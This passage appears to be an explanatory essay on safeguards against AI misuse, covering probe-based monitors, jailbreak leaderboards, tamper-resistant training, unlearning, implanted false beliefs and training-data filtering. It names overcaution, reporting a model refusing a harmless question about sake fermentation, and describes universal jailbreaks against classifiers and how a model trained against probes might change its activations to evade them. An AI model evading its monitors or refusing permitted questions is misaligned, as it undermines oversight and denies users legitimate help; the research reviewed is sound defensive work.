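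DeepMind also uses a cascade. When the probe passed the 8% of requests it was least sure about to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error are wide. The selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated for the test, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

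Gasteiger was struck by how similar Anthropic's and DeepMind's systems are, given that the companies had worked independently, but he also noted differences. Anthropic's probe reads all layers, covers both the request and the answer, and screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind's reads one middle layer and covers only the request, in a domain he considered more difficult. He concluded that probes are now "a practical and deployed component" of the safety infrastructure around leading models.

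His main reservation was that both papers deal only with misuse by people, not with models that learn to evade their probes. This could happen if a developer used a probe's alarms as a penalty in training. The model could avoid the penalty by behaving better, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the bad behavior. Training has much more control over the activations than a user's text does, so good results against red teamers are no evidence about how probes would hold up under such training.

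### What outsiders found later

Outside researchers have since tested several of these systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, reported that every system tested had been jailbroken. But for some models, the time needed to do so had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Resistance was only weakly related to capability, which fits what Ren and colleagues had found in *Safetywashing*. UK AISI later used an automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

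The broadest comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They collected 67 mostly public jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 put together by an experienced red teamer. In June and July 2026, they tested these attacks on requests about five kinds of threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

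| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than as real prices.

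For Anthropic and OpenAI, this supports Gasteiger's optimism, and it counts for more than the companies' own tests. But a clean record can prove only a little. By the formula for repeated attempts, if 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, 1,000 random ones would all fail about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so the random test alone can't rule out some 300,000 working ones. The expert attacks also failed, which makes such a large number less likely.

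Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because they are expensive to run. UK AISI succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers with such an attack, so the two results do not conflict. FAR.AI described the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

It is also hard to tell which part of a system is responsible for its result. Timm and colleagues point to more than a year of work on layered defenses at both companies, including Constitutional Classifiers. That is plausible, but they tested complete systems, including the models' own training to refuse. Gemini's poor result is equally ambiguous because it is unclear whether any probe screened FAR.AI's requests. DeepMind reports that its findings informed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but FAR.AI used the developer interface, and four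 of the five domains it tested had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave has changed his mind in the same direction as Gasteiger. Gleave worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and long doubted that anyone would solve it. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he said that defenders now seem to have the advantage against attackers who want detailed, harmful help over a long conversation. These attackers have to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. A determined expert still gets through the best systems, but needs weeks to do it.

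Gleave is more skeptical about probes than Gasteiger is. He warned that probes can make several layers of defense fail together, because they depend on the same activations as the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. This seems to conflict with Gleave's warning, but they did not compare the probe's errors with the model's own failures to refuse. An attack that changes how the model represents a request might defeat both the model's refusal and the probe. The separate classifier might then miss the attack too, because it checks only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on.

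The ranking may already be out of date for Grok. The newer Grok 4.7 High scores 93.31 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, close behind two Claude models with 98.00 and 94.61. F5 Labs is a security company, and its index uses different attacks.

FAR.AI's ranking does not account for false positives. Gleave said that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. He thinks such wide safety margins can work in biology but not in cybersecurity, where malicious code looks much like ordinary code and programmers bring in much of the revenue.

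## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Filters and refusals do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove both. The problem has become more urgent because open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's 2026 newsletter issue *AISN 79 OpenAI Agents Covert Cooperation*, UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. FAR.AI measures the "safety gap", the difference between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed, and reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that this gap is growing.

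An open-weight model therefore needs a defense inside its parameters, and the most direct one is a lack of dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, argues in its 2025 blog post *Deep Ignorance* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help an attacker if it knows nothing about the subject.

### Training a model to withstand fine-tuning

In August 2024, Gasteiger still considered it trivial to fine-tune safeguards away. That month, he covered tamper-resistant training, which researchers from Lapis Labs, the Center for AI Safety, Gray Swan and several universities had developed to prevent this. It resembles latent adversarial training, but the simulated attacker changes the model's parameters instead of its activations.

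An inner loop plays the attacker. It copies the current parameters θ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful text for K small steps:

θ_0 = θ, and θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η · ∇L_harm(θ_k)

L_harm is low when the model predicts harmful text well, and η sets the size of each step. An outer loop then changes the original parameters so that the attack would have achieved less:

min_θ λ_1 · E[ L_tamper(θ_K) ] + λ_2 · L_retain(θ)

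E is the average over different simulated attacks. L_tamper is low if the copy still lacks knowledge of the hazardous subject after the attack. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is high when the model assigns similar probabilities to many possible next words. L_retain keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

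The outer loop is hard to compute because θ_K depends on θ through every step of the attack. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

(∂θ_K/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇L_tamper(θ_K)

and the first factor is a matrix with a row and a column for each of the model's billions of parameters. The researchers treated it as the identity matrix. In other words, they computed the correction that would have helped the attacked copy and applied it to the original.

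Gasteiger saw substantial improvements over earlier methods, but the defense broke quickly when the attacker used a different fine-tuning method from the simulated one. He also found it unclear how well the defense works against other harmful training data, and how much harder it makes fine-tuning for harmless purposes. He considers all three weaknesses common in robustness work. The last one matters a lot for open models, since many people download them to fine-tune them.

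Later researchers were just as critical. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper accompanying EleutherAI's blog post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo existing techniques for making a finished model tamper-resistant.

### Unlearning

Gasteiger wrote in September 2024 that if machine unlearning has completely removed some knowledge from a model, no method should be able to recover it, including adversarial attacks. Some researchers had reported that their unlearning methods met this standard against prompt-based attacks.

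RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) was one of the strongest methods at the time. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and others had published it earlier that year together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy because they cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, without being dangerous themselves.

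RMU changes a model's activations at one chosen layer. Let h(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h′(x) those of the model in training. The method minimizes

L = ‖h′(x_f) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

averaged over the tokens of each text. Here x_f is a hazardous text that the model should forget, and x_r is a harmless one. The vector u points in a random direction, which the researchers choose once and then keep, and c makes it large. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward this meaningless vector, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second term holds the activations on harmless text in place, and α sets the balance between the two. Circuit breakers are a close relative, but they only turn the activations away from their old direction.

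For one model with 7 billion parameters, RMU reduced the score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

Researchers from ETH Zurich and Princeton led by Jakub Łucki then recovered most of the lost ability in models treated with either RMU or another common method. Gasteiger pointed out that refusal training had failed in much the same way. Others had already shown that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, even by accident, and unlearning was supposed to fix that weakness. He put "unlearning" in quotation marks and concluded that "we still need to achieve actual unlearning."

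RMU's developers had a narrower aim. They meant for companies to apply it before offering a model through their own interface, where attackers can write prompts but can't access the parameters. They also reported that fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, so RMU does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. This is a fair defense against the charge of overclaiming, but it doesn't answer Gasteiger's objection, because knowledge that returns so easily must still have been in the parameters.

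The dispute suggests a better test than a score on a set of questions, which is to train the treated model on the forgotten subject and see whether it learns much faster than a model that never knew the subject. If it does, the method had mostly hidden the knowledge.

In the January 2025 issue, Gasteiger listed *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a survey of the remaining obstacles, and gave it two sentences without assessing it. The obstacles include relearning and adversarial pressure, but also some that a more thorough method wouldn't solve. Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts are useful in medicine or defense. A model may also work out a dangerous ability from harmless facts, so there may be no separate piece of knowledge to delete. Unlearning can also conflict with other safety measures, since a model that has unlearned what a nerve agent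 is may fail to recognize a request for one.

### Replacing knowledge with false beliefs

Three months later he covered an approach from Anthropic that replaces knowledge instead of deleting it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that treat a false statement as true, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them. Using this method on a dangerous subject makes a jailbreak less useful. In Anthropic's test, the jailbroken model still answered, but the harmful information in its answers was wrong every time, which an attacker may not realize.

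The method inserted most false beliefs with 60% to 90% success on multiple-choice questions. It failed for claims that contradict too much of the model's existing knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, which the models believed only 20% to 40% of the time in strict tests. Models could also recover the true belief when asked to reason carefully. Gasteiger therefore doubted that the method would be reliable against adversaries, and he expected more capable models to be better at detecting inserted beliefs. He thought it more promising as a tool for studying models.

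Half a year later, some new evidence favored the method. The paper of the month in *Paper Highlights of October 2025* (2025) tested how deeply models believe 24 implanted facts. For plausible facts, models acted on the implanted belief nearly 100% of the time in related tasks such as writing code, compared with about 25% for a method that edits the parameters directly. They mostly kept the belief when told that they had been fine-tuned on something false, and they defended it in debates with another model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, which weakens one of his doubts from April.

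The method still worked poorly on implausible facts, with belief rates below 40% under pressure. Researchers could also train probes to distinguish most implanted facts from genuine ones. In *Paper Highlights of October 2025*, Gasteiger concluded that the method shows promise for safety applications but leaves traces that more advanced models might exploit.

For open-weight models, a more important gap seems to be that the tests he describes did not retrain the models, but only challenged them in conversation or gave them more time to think. An attacker who downloads a model can fine-tune it on correct documents, and nothing in these results suggests that a false belief would survive that for long. The method also gives honest users, such as doctors and chemists, the same false answers about the edited subject as it gives attackers.

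### Leaving documents out of the training data

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Pretraining data filtering avoids that but requires training a model from scratch. When Gasteiger announced his August 2025 issue on Bluesky, he marked filtering as the main topic, as he does with his papers of the month. The paper was very probably *Deep Ignorance*, since it appeared that month and in January 2026 he referred back to limits found in "the EleutherAI paper".

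O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on data with and without material related to biological weapons. To filter the data, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag potentially problematic documents, then a classifier to select which of those to drop. This takes little compute because most of the data never goes through the classifier. The filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

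So far this resembles the result for RMU, but the filtered models held up better when the researchers tried to teach them what they had missed. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of two thousand long books. They had no hidden knowledge to uncover and had to learn the subject from the beginning.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a hazardous document that an attacker puts in its prompt. According to *Prophet Arena*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that summarizes the paper, models were more robust when the researchers combined filtering with safety methods applied after training, but even the combination failed once attackers gave the model harmful data. An agent with a search tool might find such documents by itself.

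Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has since become more critical of it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that it painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and says it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. He played down the threat from fine-tuning when writing the paper in the summer of 2025 because models then gave no obvious help to attackers who already had search tools or the relevant data. Someone able to collect a large hazardous training set therefore hardly needed the model. That argument gets weaker as models get better at using the data.

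In the same month, Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin above random guessing fell by 33%, and they kept their useful abilities. This is a smaller change than it sounds. If guessing gives 25% and an unfiltered model scores 34%, the filtered model would score 31%. Because the unfiltered model barely beat chance, the experiment can't show how much filtering would reduce the harmful capabilities of a much more capable model.

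Filtering may also work less well for models that learn from DNA and proteins. Their developers leave the sequences of dangerous pathogens out of the training data. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in these models and that common techniques can recover it, based on tests by Princeton, Scale AI, SecureBio and others. This is probably because pathogens share much of their biology with organisms that remain in the data. If so, the same problem could affect language models in any field where harmless texts cover most of the dangerous skill.

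Gasteiger had mentioned another difficulty a month before. The paper of the month in *Paper Highlights, July '25* (2025) showed that a model can pick up another model's preferences, such as a liking for owls, by training on strings of numbers the other model wrote. He noted that this could undermine safety measures that filter training data, because the numbers look innocent. But the effect occurs only if both models started from the same base model. Since the experiment concerned preferences, it is also a bigger problem for keeping bad dispositions out of a model than for keeping out knowledge about weapons.

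### Filtering single tokens

Dropping whole documents is crude. A long biology textbook may contain one dangerous page, and a harmless news story may contain one dangerous sentence. In January 2026, Gasteiger covered work by an Anthropic researcher and an independent one who filtered individual tokens instead. In the simpler version, the model still reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them:

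L = −Σ_t m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

The factor m_t is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others, so flagged tokens add nothing to the loss. In the stricter version, the researchers replaced the flagged tokens with a special placeholder, so the model never sees them.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. To label the tokens cheaply, they produced rough labels with an interpretability tool, then trained a small language model on those labels. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models lost less biology knowledge when the researchers filtered tokens than when they filtered documents.

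The researchers expressed the effect as a slowdown in compute. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the slowdown grew with model size. For the largest model, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and 7,000-fold with token removal.

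If these factors held for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, document filtering would leave it knowing as much medicine as a model trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Token removal would reduce its medical knowledge to that of a model trained with about a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. Nobody knows whether the factors do hold at that scale. Training a model with 1.8 billion parameters usually takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 250,000 times fewer than 10²⁶.

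The filtered models were also ten times as robust as RMU against fine-tuning that tried to restore the medical knowledge, and this advantage grew with scale too. When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, those with token filtering refused them twice as often as the others and still behaved normally on unrelated requests, so a model can apparently recognize questions it should refuse even when it knows little about the subject.

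Gasteiger judged token filtering more effective and more precise than document filtering, and suggested combining it with a related technique that restricts which parameters learn from the flagged text. He cautioned that the models were still small and that medicine is much easier to distinguish from other subjects than dual-use knowledge about weapons is. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in its prompt. Gasteiger connected the last point to EleutherAI's findings.

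In the same issue, Gasteiger covered a finding by researchers from MATS, Anthropic and Scale AI that training open-weight models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful ability between the two. He concluded that safeguards on outputs have fundamental limits when attackers can combine several models, and he expected the threat to grow as the leading models improve. Classifiers like Anthropic's can't easily stop this, since each answer is harmless by itself. He saw some hope in removing specific capabilities, but the result is also a problem for data filtering, because users can later teach a model a subject that its developer kept out of the training data.

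### Filtering in practice

Some developers already filter their training data for safety, but outsiders can rarely tell how well it works. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that OpenAI and others had reported such filtering without describing their methods, how much data they removed or how it affected the model's capabilities. *Paper Highlights, July '25* mentions that OpenAI also maliciously fine-tuned its own open-weight models to see how dangerous they could become.

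Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because much of it is knowledge of how software works and where it fails, which a good programming model has to learn anyway. Removing all of that knowledge would make a model much safer, but few programmers would want to use it.
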